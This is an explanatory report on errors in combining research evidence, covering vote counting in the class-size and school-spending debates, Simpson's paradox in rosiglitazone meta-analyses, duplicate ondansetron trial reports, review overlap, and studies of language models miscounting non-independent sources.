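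The ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.57 although no reported result changed, so the "no relationship" conclusion depended heavily on the weights. The increase is weaker evidence that smaller classes work. The p-values give the probability of a ratio at least as high as the one observed if positive and negative results were equally likely in 59 independent studies. Under equal weighting, the p-value is just above the usual threshold. The calculation also treats all 59 studies as having a known direction, although 14% of the weight belonged to results without one. Without those results, the p-value would be nearer 0.08. All four rows are also counts, which do not show how much students gain from a smaller class.

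Responding to an earlier version of Krueger's analysis, Hanushek (2000) argued in *Evidence, Politics, and the Class Size Debate* that one vote per study gives too much weight to poor studies. Over 40% of the publications with a single estimate used averages for whole states, compared with 4% of all estimates. States set much of their own education policy, so a state with more teachers per pupil may also have better policies of other kinds. In a comparison of state averages, the effects of those policies would look like effects of class size. The results fit this concern. Almost two thirds of the estimates from state averages were positive and significant. Among estimates from within a single state, where policy is largely the same for every school, 11% were significantly positive and 18% significantly negative.

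Krueger had a personal stake in the choice of weights. He had written two of the 59 publications with David Card, and both found significant benefits. Equal weighting raised their combined share of the total from 0.7% to 3.4%. Hanushek added that one of them should not have been included because it did not control for family background.

Hanushek also defended publications with many estimates, because class size may matter more for some grades or groups of students than for others, and researchers often cannot combine results from different tests. He found almost no correlation (0.07) between the number of estimates in a publication and the size of its samples, which weakens the idea that researchers had split their data into samples too small to detect an effect.

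Krueger answered by examining the nine studies individually, and several were very weak. One supplied 14 estimates from data on 39 secondary schools in Chicago, 22 in Atlanta and 176 in a national sample, and its author estimated more parameters than he had data points. Three of the nine controlled for both spending per pupil and class size. Such a regression compares schools that spend the same amount per pupil, so a school with smaller classes must be paying its teachers less or spending less on something else. It cannot show what happens when a school gets extra money to hire more teachers.

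Each economist found serious faults in the studies to which the other gave more weight. Hanushek's point about state averages is a good reason to distrust some of Krueger's positive results. However, Hanushek's strictest test is another count of significant results. He kept only studies from within a single state that followed individual students' progress, and noted that just one of the 23 remaining estimates was significantly positive. Without knowing the power of those 23 regressions, a reader can't tell whether there was little effect to find or the regressions were unlikely to detect one. Weighting studies by their number of estimates is still hard to defend, because that number has no particular connection with quality. Weighting them equally removes that distortion but still gives bad studies as much weight as good ones.

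Krueger thought no weighting could make up for weak evidence. "Research is not democratic," he wrote, and he put more trust in one large experiment, Tennessee's Project STAR. Starting in the mid-1980s, it randomly assigned 11,600 young children and their teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 students or regular classes of 22 to 25. Children in the small classes did better.

Hanushek's collection left out estimates from the main analysis of the STAR experiment because that analysis did not control for family background, even though random assignment should make such controls unnecessary. He also had doubts about STAR because the gain was under 0.2 standard deviations and came almost entirely in a child's first year in a small class, and because only 48% of the children who started in kindergarten stayed in the experiment for all four years.

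### Evidence from changes in policy

Better ways of combining the old regressions could not settle whether spending more on schools raises achievement. Hedges and colleagues tried again in 2016, with newer studies and improved statistical methods. Of 95 eligible studies, 24 measured spending per pupil, and only six of those had the necessary controls and reported enough detail to combine. In the three that compared school districts, an extra $1,000 per pupil was associated with a gain of 1.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.59 to 3.87. The reviewers took this to indicate that spending was unrelated to achievement at the district level, though they also stressed how weak the evidence was. An interval that wide is compatible with both enormous benefits and enormous harm, so it does not show whether spending affects achievement.

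The deeper problem was the design of the studies. Brookings' *A State-Level Perspective on School Spending and Educational Outcomes* (2025) explains that other factors can affect both spending and results, so a correlation between them does not show what spending causes. Researchers have therefore looked for spending changes that arose for reasons unrelated to students' prospects, such as court rulings or new funding formulas.

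Jackson and Mackevicius found 31 studies of this kind for the 2021 version of their meta-analysis. None of the studies in Hanushek's 2003 review met their criteria. Jackson and Mackevicius converted each study's results to the effect of an extra $1,000 per pupil each year for four years, in 2018 dollars, and then combined these effects with a random-effects model.

In the published version, *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?* (Jackson and Mackevicius, 2024), test scores rose by an average of 0.0316 standard deviations, a little over one percentile point for an average student, and college attendance rose by 2.8 percentage points. The effects varied a good deal. According to the 2021 version, which had a slightly higher average for test scores, 90% of new policies of this size would change scores by between −0.007 and 0.078 standard deviations, and more than 91% would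 raise them.

Handel and Hanushek (2022), in *U.S. School Finance*, reviewed the same kind of evidence and reached a conclusion much like Hanushek's earlier one. They found that effects vary widely and depend on how schools use the money, and that researchers cannot yet say when schools will use it well. According to a summary of the review by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the median effect of 10% more spending on test scores across 16 studies was 0.07 standard deviations, and the estimates ranged from −0.244 to 0.543. Seven of the 16 estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

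The two reviews hardly differ on the typical effect. ExcelinEd (2023), an education advocacy group, put both on a common scale of $1,000 per pupil for four years. Jackson and Mackevicius's weighted average came to about 0.032 standard deviations, and Handel and Hanushek's median to about 0.056. Comparing an average with a median is rough, but Handel and Hanushek, who are more sceptical about spending, have the larger typical effect. The median of 0.07 for 10% more spending is also a tenth of the 0.7 that Hedges, Laine and Greenwald estimated in 1994, so Hanushek was right to find their figure unbelievable.

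The remaining dispute is about the spread of the effects. Jackson and Mackevicius estimated that 76 to 88% of the variation across studies reflected real differences in effect rather than chance. They still consider the average useful, because most of the predicted range lies above zero. Handel and Hanushek treat the variation as the main finding. They see no clear support in American evidence for specific policies such as smaller classes or new buildings, and emphasise that a meaningful share of estimates are not significant.

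That last argument deserves little weight, for the reasons Hedges and Olkin gave. The variation is a more serious concern for a legislator who has to choose one policy. Jackson and Mackevicius also found signs that some imprecise studies with negative results were missing from the literature, although correcting for this made little difference.

Some participants also have a professional interest in the answer, because American courts regularly rule on whether states fund their schools adequately. Hanushek discloses that he has testified for both plaintiffs and defendants in such cases. The Shanker Institute's *Does Money Matter in Education?*, from an organisation linked to a teachers' union, concludes without qualification that more funding improves outcomes and that cuts hurt them. The average effect in the recent studies supports this in general, but the predicted range of effects includes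 spending increases that don't improve outcomes.

### When a reviewer may count

The Cochrane handbook now rules out Hanushek's method, but McKenzie and Brennan allow the count by direction and the sign test described earlier when studies report too little for a better method. openMetaAnalysis' *Vote Counting with the Binomial Test and Wilson Confidence Interval Calculator* quotes the handbook's suggested wording for a comparison in which 10 of 12 studies favoured midwife-led care. The wording includes the share of studies favouring that care (83%), its confidence interval (55% to 95%) and the p-value (0.039).

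Bushman and Wang recommend that reviewers rely on vote counting alone, even in its more sophisticated forms, only if no study reports enough information to calculate an effect size. If some studies do, reviewers can combine the estimate from vote counting with the estimate from effect sizes.

About 28 of the 31 studies in Jackson and Mackevicius's data found a positive effect. This direction count is strong evidence that spending helps, because 28 or more positive results would occur less than once in 430,000 tries if spending made no difference. But the count would be the same if the average gain were ten times larger, so a school board needs the pooled estimate to judge what it might get for its money.

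Counting also ignores the size of each study, so it can produce false positives as well as miss real effects. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online statistics textbook, gives an example with two small studies, totalling 50 participants, that found large, significant effects and one study of 550 participants that found almost no effect. A count of significant results favours an effect by two to one. Counting by direction would not help if the large study's tiny effect were positive.

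The Cochrane rule also does not specify what counts as one vote. Hanushek's 277 class-size estimates include about 115 positive and 107 negative ones, so counting estimates by direction would also have supported his verdict. But the test used with such a count assumes that the votes are independent, and 48 of the estimates came from two papers that shared data.

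## Rosiglitazone: adding up patients across trials

Hanushek's tallies left out the size of each effect. A reviewer who keeps every number can still get the direction of an effect wrong by adding up the patients from all the trials as if they had been in a single trial. This happened with rosiglitazone, a type 2 diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia.

Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, combined 42 randomised trials in which patients took rosiglitazone for more than 24 weeks. They had no access to patient records, so they got counts from published papers, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents and GSK's online register of trial results. They counted 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 control patients, who took a placebo or other diabetes drugs.

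Their combined odds ratio was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. The odds of a heart attack are the number of patients who had one divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is the odds with the drug divided by the odds without it. For events this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the risk ratio, so rosiglitazone seemed to raise the risk of a heart attack by about 43%.

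### Two answers from the same counts

Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, tried the simpler calculation and added up all the patients:

| Group | Heart attacks | Patients | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone | 86 | 15,556 | 0.55% |
| Control | 72 | 12,277 | 0.59% |

The crude odds ratio from these totals is (86 / 15,470) / (72 / 12,205), or 0.94, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.29. The drug now looks slightly protective, although the result is far from significant.

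Checking each source cannot distinguish the two results, because both use the same heart attack counts from the same 42 trials. A summary could report that 0.55% of patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks, compared with 0.59% of controls, and cite Nissen and Wolski, whose totals give those percentages. A careful checker might notice that Rücker and Schumacher's table has ten fewer patients than the original paper, but this doesn't change either result.

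### How the direction reverses

Two invented trials show what goes wrong. In both, the drug raises the risk of a heart attack by half. The short trial has few heart attacks, and most of its patients get the drug. The long trial has many heart attacks, and only a few of its patients get the drug.

| | Heart attacks with the drug | Heart attacks without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 1.5 |
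| Long trial | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 160 of 4,000 (4%) | 1.5 |
| Added together | 120 of 5,000 (2.4%) | 170 of 5,000 (3.4%) | 0.71 |

Any weighted average of the two risk ratios is 1.5, but the totals suggest that the drug prevents heart attacks. The crude risk in each group is an average of its risks in the two trials, weighted by where its patients came from:

- with the drug: 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.4%
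- without it: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%

Most of the patients on the drug were in the short trial, where heart attacks were rare in both groups, while most of the controls were in the long trial, where heart attacks were common. The totals therefore mix the drug's effect with the difference between the trials, which is larger here. Randomisation does not prevent this, because it makes the groups comparable only within each trial.

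The reversal can happen only if the trials differ in both their underlying risk and the share of patients given the drug. If each trial had given the drug to half its patients, the crude risks would have been 3.75% and 2.5%, and their ratio would again be 1.5. The ratio would be the same for any other split, as long as both trials used it.

The rosiglitazone trials had very different splits, as Nissen and Wolski's figures show:

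| Trials | Patients on rosiglitazone | Control patients | Share on rosiglitazone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trials submitted to the FDA for approval | 1,967 | 793 | 71% |
| 35 other trials from GSK's register | 9,502 | 5,961 | 61% |
| DREAM | 2,635 | 2,634 | 50% |
| ADOPT | 1,456 | 2,895 | 33% |

Part of the imbalance comes from trials with more than two groups. Nissen and Wolski combined all the rosiglitazone groups within a trial, so many small trials had more patients on rosiglitazone than in the control group. ADOPT compared rosiglitazone with two other drugs, so its control group was twice as large as its rosiglitazone group. Rücker and Schumacher found that many trials with a high share of patients on rosiglitazone were short and had few heart attacks, while one large trial contributed many heart attacks to the control total. ADOPT fits the description of that large trial, as it supplied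 24% of all control patients but only 9% of those on rosiglitazone.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 article by Edward Simpson. In the strict form, the combined data show the opposite of what every subgroup shows. Rücker and Schumacher describe the rosiglitazone case as a milder form, since the individual trials did not all agree and the reversed result was not statistically significant. They also warn that the usual statistics for measuring disagreement between trials do not detect the problem. Those statistics measure how much the drug's effect varies between trials, and in the invented example it does not vary.

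Methods that keep the trials separate avoid the reversal. Nissen and Wolski used Peto's method, which compares the observed number of events on the drug in each trial, Oᵢ, with the number expected if the drug made no difference, Eᵢ:

odds ratio = exp(Σ(Oᵢ − Eᵢ) / ΣVᵢ)

Vᵢ measures how much Oᵢ would vary by chance. In the invented short trial, 70 patients had heart attacks and 80% of all patients took the drug, so we would expect 56 of the heart attacks in the drug group, but there were 60. In the long trial we would expect 44, and there were again 60. Across both trials, the drug group had 20 more heart attacks than expected. If we look only at the totals, half the patients took the drug, so we would expect 145 of the 290 heart attacks in the drug group, and the 120 that occurred there seem to be 25 too few.

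We can make the same comparison for rosiglitazone. The published odds ratio and interval imply about 73 expected heart attacks on the drug, so the 86 observed were about 13 more than expected. The totals alone would give an expected number of 88. An excess of 13 is a small basis for a conclusion about such a widely used drug, and Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change their result.

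Reversals like this are uncommon. Rücker and Schumacher checked 157 other meta-analyses and found nine in which simple addition changed the direction of the effect, and none of the nine results was significant. But according to *Does Male Circumcision Protect against Sexually Transmitted Infections?*, a 1999 meta-analysis of circumcision and HIV produced Simpson's paradox by simply pooling the data, and textbooks now use it as a warning.

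### Trials in which nobody had a heart attack

The crude total is wrong, but statisticians disagreed about what should replace it. One dispute was about how to treat trials with no events. Nissen and Wolski left out six eligible trials that had no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, and four of the 42 they kept had no heart attacks. The odds ratio for a trial with no events is zero divided by zero, so the trial adds nothing to the average.

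According to the Cochrane handbook, it is standard practice to leave these trials out because they contain no information about the relative size of an effect. Some statisticians prefer to include them because they are still evidence that heart attacks were rare in the patients studied, and dropping them may exaggerate the harm.

*Rosiglitazone* (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009) added 12 trials from GSK's website that met the original criteria but had no events, bringing the total to 54. It included them by using the risk difference, which subtracts one group's risk from the other's and so works even when both are zero. The increase in heart attacks was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke, who had published their own meta-analysis of the drug, objected in a reply that a zero may mean either that no patient had a heart attack or that nobody reported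 one.

A common alternative is to add half an event to each count, but this brings back the problem of unequal groups. Suppose a trial had 200 patients on rosiglitazone, 100 controls and no heart attacks. The corrected odds ratio is (0.5 / 200.5) / (0.5 / 100.5), or 0.50, so a trial with no heart attacks counts as weak evidence that the drug halves the risk. A different correction adds two thirds of an event to the larger group and one third to the smaller, which gives a ratio of 1.

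In some trials, the controls took another diabetes drug instead of rosiglitazone. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups, the evidence of harm became stronger. The p-value for heart attacks fell to 0.01, and the result for cardiovascular deaths also became significant, with a p-value of 0.03.

George Diamond and colleagues criticised the 2007 paper for not testing how much its conclusions depended on such choices, HealthDay reported. Their own methods gave odds ratios for heart attacks between 1.26 and 1.36, most of them not statistically significant. Friedrich and colleagues thought these estimates were probably too low, because inverse-variance weighting and a related method tend to underestimate effects when events are very rare.

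These choices moved the result back and forth across the 0.05 line, but almost all the estimates still pointed towards harm.

### RECORD and the American restrictions

Nissen and Wolski wrote that a large trial designed to measure heart risks would be more convincing than their meta-analysis. One such trial, RECORD, was already under way, and Home, Pocock and colleagues published its final results in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (2009). RECORD compared rosiglitazone plus one of two standard diabetes drugs with a combination of the two standard drugs in 4,447 patients. It was open-label, so patients and doctors knew which drugs each patient was taking.

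After an average of 5.5 years, the two groups had almost the same rate of cardiovascular hospitalisation or death. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.99 (interval 0.85 to 1.16). For heart attacks alone, it was 1.14 (interval 0.80 to 1.63). The review *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* calls the heart attack result inconclusive because there were so few events. Its interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase reported in 2007, so RECORD could not rule out either.

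Nissen and, eventually, FDA reviewers also raised many questions about the trial's conduct and data, according to NEJM (2013). In September 2010 the FDA decided to restrict the drug, citing data that suggested a higher risk of heart attacks. Under the rules, patients could take it only if they were already doing well on it, or if other drugs could not control their blood sugar and they did not want pioglitazone, a related drug (FDA, 2011). European regulators suspended rosiglitazone.

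The FDA also required GSK to commission an independent review of RECORD's events. Researchers at Duke University carried it out and found no increased risk (Duke Health, *Re-Analysis of Diabetes Drug Finds No Higher Heart Attack Risk*, 2013). In November 2013 the FDA lifted the prescribing restrictions, explaining that the RECORD data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007 (quoted in American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). The remaining special requirements ended in 2015 (FDA, 2015).

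The FDA's statement was accurate, but failing to confirm a risk is different from ruling it out. Reviewing the events again could correct mistakes in how the investigators had classified them, but it could not make RECORD larger or change the fact that patients knew which drug they were taking. The result gave good reason to doubt an increase as large as 43%, but much weaker reason to think there was no increase.

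### Reanalysis with patient-level data

GSK later gave outside researchers access to individual patients' records. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, used them to reanalyse 33 trials with 21,156 patients. They could compare the records with the summaries used in earlier meta-analyses for 29 trials, and they found more heart attacks in the records for 26 of these. An author who copied every summary correctly could therefore still have had the wrong counts. The undercounting seems to have mattered little here, because the records and the summaries gave broadly similar odds ratios for the same trials.

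The main estimate for heart attacks was an odds ratio of 1.17, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.51. Adding 103 trials for which only summaries were available reduced it to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35). Across all methods and combinations of data, the ratio ranged from 1.07 to 1.30, and most of the intervals just included 1. Correcting for unequal group sizes in trials without events gave somewhat higher estimates than adding half an event everywhere. Wallach and colleagues concluded that the drug probably modestly raises the risk of heart attacks, but the strength of the evidence varies.

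The evidence on heart failure is much firmer. The odds ratio was 1.54 (interval 1.14 to 2.09), and RECORD also had more cases on rosiglitazone, with 119 compared with 61 in a control group of almost the same size.

Even patient-level data cannot correct every weakness in the trials. Wallach and colleagues judged that 30 of the 34 trials with patient records, including RECORD, had a high or unclear risk of bias from missing outcomes. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes an overlapping set of 54 trials. In about two thirds of them, control patients were more likely to drop out than patients taking rosiglitazone. If investigators stopped recording heart attacks when a patient left, they had more time to observe heart attacks in the rosiglitazone groups, which would make the drug look more harmful than it was.

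Wallach and colleagues' data contain another reversal. For a combined outcome of heart attacks, heart failure and deaths, they report 274 events among 11,837 patients on rosiglitazone, 219 among 9,319 controls, and an odds ratio of 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61). Dividing the totals gives 2.31% with the drug and 2.35% without it. A reader who checked the odds ratio against the totals printed beside it could easily conclude, wrongly, that the odds ratio was an error.

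## Ondansetron and later experiments: one study counted more than once

Adding up the rosiglitazone patients gave a misleading answer even though each patient was counted only once. A synthesis can also mislead by counting some patients two or three times, which happens when an author treats several papers on one trial as separate trials.

Duplicate publication can be legitimate. Researchers may reanalyse an important trial or translate a report, and readers can allow for this if the new paper clearly cites the old one. Covert duplication means republishing data without disclosing the earlier publication.

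### Nine trials in 23 reports

Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured how covert duplication affected the evidence on ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery. They were writing a systematic review of the drug when they noticed one large trial had appeared three times. They then searched for every full report of a randomised trial of ondansetron in surgical patients and found 84, dating from 1991 to September 1996. According to these reports, 11,980 patients had received the drug.

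Nine of the trials accounted for 23 of the reports, so 14 reports were duplicates. The true totals were 70 trials and 8,645 patients on ondansetron. Duplicates made up 17% of the reports and contributed 28% of the patients counted. Anyone who treated each report as a separate trial would have counted 39% too many patients.

The duplicates were hard to recognise. Four pairs of reports described identical trials but had no author in common. Other duplicates gave different patient numbers, appeared in another language, added a new treatment group or merged the old data with data from another trial. Two papers cited the matching report without mentioning that the patients were the same.

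Tramèr and colleagues compared the results and patient details in the reports and wrote to the authors when they suspected that two reports described the same trial. Authors confirmed five duplicated trials, and the manufacturer confirmed a sixth. For two more, the authors did not reply, but the outcomes in each pair of reports were identical. For the ninth, a footnote in a preliminary report mentioned a full paper to come. The manufacturer also supplied a list of ondansetron studies, which included nearly all 23 reports but did not show which were duplicates.

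Checking each source separately would have been unlikely to reveal the problem, and specialists missed it too. A widely cited review of ondansetron, a standard textbook and an article on the ethics of antiemetic trials had all cited duplicates alongside the originals. While Tramèr and colleagues were writing their paper, a peer-reviewed journal published another duplicate, with 226 patients on ondansetron.

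To measure the effect on a meta-analysis, they pooled the trials that compared a 4 mg intravenous dose with placebo, the comparison with the most duplicates. They reported the results as the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive the drug to prevent vomiting in one who would have vomited on placebo. A lower number means a more effective drug. The last column shows 100 divided by this number, which is how many patients in every 100 the drug spares from vomiting.

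| Reports pooled | Number needed to treat | 95% confidence interval | Patients spared per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 trials without duplicates | 9.5 | 6.9 to 15 | 10.5 |
| Original reports of 3 duplicated trials | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 | 25.6 |
| 6 duplicates of those 3 trials | 3.3 | 2.8 to 3.8 | 30.3 |
| All 19 trials, each counted once | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.9 | 15.6 |
| All 25 reports | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.6 | 20.4 |

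Including the duplicates lowered the number needed to treat from 6.4 to 4.9. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a 23% overestimate of the drug's efficacy, calculated as (6.4 − 4.9) / 6.4. Measured instead in patients spared per 100, the estimate rises from 15.6 to 20.4, or by 31%. The drug works on either estimate, but the duplicates moved the result just inside the range the researchers had defined beforehand as clinically relevant.

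Duplicates can also make a drug look safer. As a rule of thumb, if none of n patients has a side effect, its true rate is probably below 3/n. For a side effect that nobody in these trials had, counting the duplicates would lower this limit from about 1 in 2,900 to about 1 in 4,000, even though no more patients had been observed.

### Why the average shifts and the interval narrows

Counting a trial more than once narrows the confidence interval, regardless of what the trial found. Meta-analysis formulas treat each entry as a separate group of patients. If an author enters one trial k times, the standard error calculated from those entries is the trial's own standard error divided by √k. With two entries, the interval is 29% narrower than it should be.

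Counting trials more than once changes the average only if they differ from the rest, as they did here. In the three duplicated trials, ondansetron appeared to spare about 26 patients per 100, compared with about 11 in the other 16. Judging from the pooled figures, these three trials had about a third of the total weight when each was counted once, and over half when all their reports were counted. The duplicate reports also showed slightly better results than the originals, which was possible because several covered only part of a trial's data.

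Tramèr and colleagues found that trials with larger effects were significantly more likely to have duplicates. The manufacturer seems to have sponsored all nine duplicated trials, and a company has an interest in repeating its best results. A more innocent explanation is that large trials run at several hospitals, and investigators at each may want a paper of their own. Only three trials in this comparison had duplicates, so the link between effect size and duplication could be quite different for another drug.

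The three small trials at the start of this report show a further problem. Entering trial B twice cut the calculated standard error from 0.82 to 0.63, but B is still only one trial. With 80% of the weight on B and 10% each on A and C, the true standard error of the average is:

√(0.1² × 2² + 0.8² × 1² + 0.1² × 2²) = 0.85

The new average is therefore slightly less precise than the original one, though its interval looks much narrower.

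### Overlap between reviews

Authors can also double-count trials when they combine systematic reviews. A review of reviews, usually called an overview, may report that four reviews favour a treatment even though all four include the same large trial. The same can happen in a shorter summary that cites several meta-analyses.

Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, introduced a measure of this overlap called the corrected covered area. To calculate it, the author of an overview draws a grid with one row for each primary publication and one column for each review, and ticks the cells where a review includes a publication. Then:

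corrected covered area = (N − r) / (rc − r)

N is the total number of ticks, r is the number of rows and c is the number of columns. Every publication has at least one tick, so N − r is the number of repeat appearances and rc − r is the largest possible number. The result is 0% if no publication appears in more than one review and 100% if every review includes every publication.

In Pieper and colleagues' example, four reviews include 12 different publications, or 22 if each publication is counted once for every review that includes it. The corrected covered area is (22 − 12) / (4 × 12 − 12), or 10/36, which is 28%. They describe overlap of up to 5% as slight and overlap above 15% as very high.

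One large review can make the overlap look much smaller. Suppose three reviews each include the same five publications and a fourth includes 50 different ones. There are 65 ticks, 55 rows and four columns, so the result is 10/165, or 6%. This counts as moderate overlap, although three of the four reviews rest on the same evidence. Calculating the measure for each pair of reviews would show 100% overlap for three of the six pairs and 0% for the other three. Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*, recommend reporting both the overall figure and the figures for pairs.

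They also describe the cut-offs as arbitrary and show that the score depends heavily on how an author draws the grid. They recalculated it in 16 ways for each of seven overviews. The score ranged from 5.2% to 18.7% for one overview but varied by only 1.2 percentage points for another. The 18.7% figure came from a grid that covered only the main outcome and allowed for publications that some reviews could not have included, such as those published too late.

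The corrected covered area counts publications, so it does not reflect the size of each study or reveal covert duplicates. If one review included an original ondansetron report and another included its duplicate, the two reports would be in separate rows and would not seem to overlap. Bracchiglione and colleagues tried grouping publications from the same study into one row, which made little difference in their sample. They suggest that many reviewers had already cited only one article per study.

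Many overviews don't mention overlap. Pieper and colleagues found no mention of it in 28 of 60 overviews (47%) from 2009 to 2011. Bracchiglione and colleagues found much the same in early 2023, with no mention in 85 of 193 overviews (44%).

There is no ideal way to deal with overlap. Keeping only one of several overlapping reviews loses any studies that appear only in the others. Going back to the original studies solves the double counting but turns the overview into a new systematic review. Overlap can also be informative. If several teams apply different methods to the same trials and agree, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on one team's choices, although their agreement adds no new patients.

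### Language models and second papers from one trial

An AI system that combines medical papers also has to recognise when two of them describe the same trial and take this into account. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*.

One of their cases concerned erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. The model started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The other two papers were a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. In the recognition task, the model received both and had to pick the one from an independent trial. In the evidence task, it received only one of them and judged the combined evidence, including whether the added paper was independent corroboration. Each call to the model started afresh, so its answer in one task could not affect the other.

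GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that now has several successors, recognised the independent trial in all 10 calls. But in the evidence task, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all 5 calls. The results were the same in two other cases, on an asthma drug and a class of drugs for kidney disease. The model handled exact repeats of a report correctly, so it mainly had trouble when a second paper from the same trial contained a new analysis.

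Two much smaller models showed the same pattern in some cases, Qwen3-4B in two of the three and Ministral-3-8B in one. The researchers could not use Qwen's evidence answers in the remaining case because they did not follow the required format. Two other small models did not reliably recognise the independent trial.

Krishna and colleagues then tried a remedy on two more cases, early HIV treatment and a drug combination for lung cancer. They gave the models study identifiers and told them to combine the evidence by trial. In both cases, GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 of 5 calls to none, and it still counted the independent trial every time. Ministral's errors fell from 5 to none in the lung cancer case. The instruction did not help Qwen3-4B or another small model, Gemma-3-4B, which made the error in every call before and after. Because the identifiers came with the instruction, the experiment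 does not show whether GPT-5.5 could have grouped the papers from ordinary publication details.

The main result rests on only three cases, and the test of the remedy on two. GPT-5.5's 15 errors came from three inputs, five from each, so Krishna and colleagues avoid double-counting by treating each case, not each call, as one piece of evidence. Wrongly marking a paper as independent doesn't necessarily make the verdict wrong, since one good trial may be enough to support a claim. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5 miscounted the supporting trials, but not how often such a mistake would change a conclusion.

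Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap between recognising a feature of the evidence and using it. They gave 13 models invented scenarios in which sources disagreed. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better track record 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not change when the researchers swapped the sources' records.

The researchers also varied whether reports rested on independent evidence. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but the newer GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended almost entirely on track records and the timing of events. The scenarios had no single correct answer, so a small shift is not necessarily a mistake. But developers can't assume that a newer model's choices will depend more on whether its sources are independent.

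### Copied news reports

AI research systems also find news articles on the web, and many of these repeat the same story. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. Their software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 82% were real copies, mostly agency stories, articles shared within a media group and syndicated content. The rest matched because of standard text such as login pages. Removing this text before matching raised the accuracy to 97% and barely changed the share of articles linked to a near-copy. The true share is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only about 28% of the collection, so the search would have missed many copies.

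To test how copies affect language models, Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models that ran on the researchers' own computers, while the two Gemini models are larger Google systems. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Ten identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are reprints of one story |
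|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, as expected, because nothing in the reports distinguished the two. A model that counted sources correctly would therefore treat three copies like one report, but might still accept the claim. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted claims much more often after three copies than after one. The increases were not statistically significant for the Gemini models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report.

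The number of outlets seemed to matter as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Both models accepted the false claims less often with ten copies than with three. Metales and colleagues did not explain this drop, though they ruled out prompt length as the cause for phi4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake when given the note about reprints. It had accepted 64% of the claims after one report, so it should have accepted about as many after three reprints of one report. It accepted none, and it also rejected the true claims. The researchers conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

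Removing copies before they reach the model worked better. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues gave each model only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied false claims that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while their average acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points. When the researchers tested the method on 15,084 real articles with invented claims inserted, the share of copied false claims that the model phi4 accepted fell from more than half to 9%.

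This approach depends on finding the copies. The software, which compared short runs of words, detected 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Even 92% is too low for a rule that accepts any claim with two seemingly independent sources. If a false story has ten lightly edited copies, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that the software misses at least one, which then looks like a second source.

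Comparing the names and figures in two articles worked better when the text had been rewritten. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But when journalists had written their own articles from a shared source, such as a press release, it caught only 17% of them, because journalists usually add names and figures. A second paper from a clinical trial probably presents the same difficulty, because it has new text and new numbers. Trial registration numbers are a better guide where they are available, and Krishna and colleagues used them to identify papers from the same trial.

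Models are harder to mislead about people and events they already have some knowledge of. Without a report, phi4 accepted 7% of false claims that contradicted well-known facts, and with three copies of a report it accepted 24%. Copied reports may therefore have less influence on a medical question that a model has some knowledge of than they did on claims about invented people.

### When counting once discards evidence

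Telling an author or a model to count each source only once can be too strict. A second paper from a trial may report longer follow-up or a different outcome. Two studies from one laboratory may share a faulty instrument but have entirely different participants. In these cases, the second report adds some evidence, though less than an independent study would.

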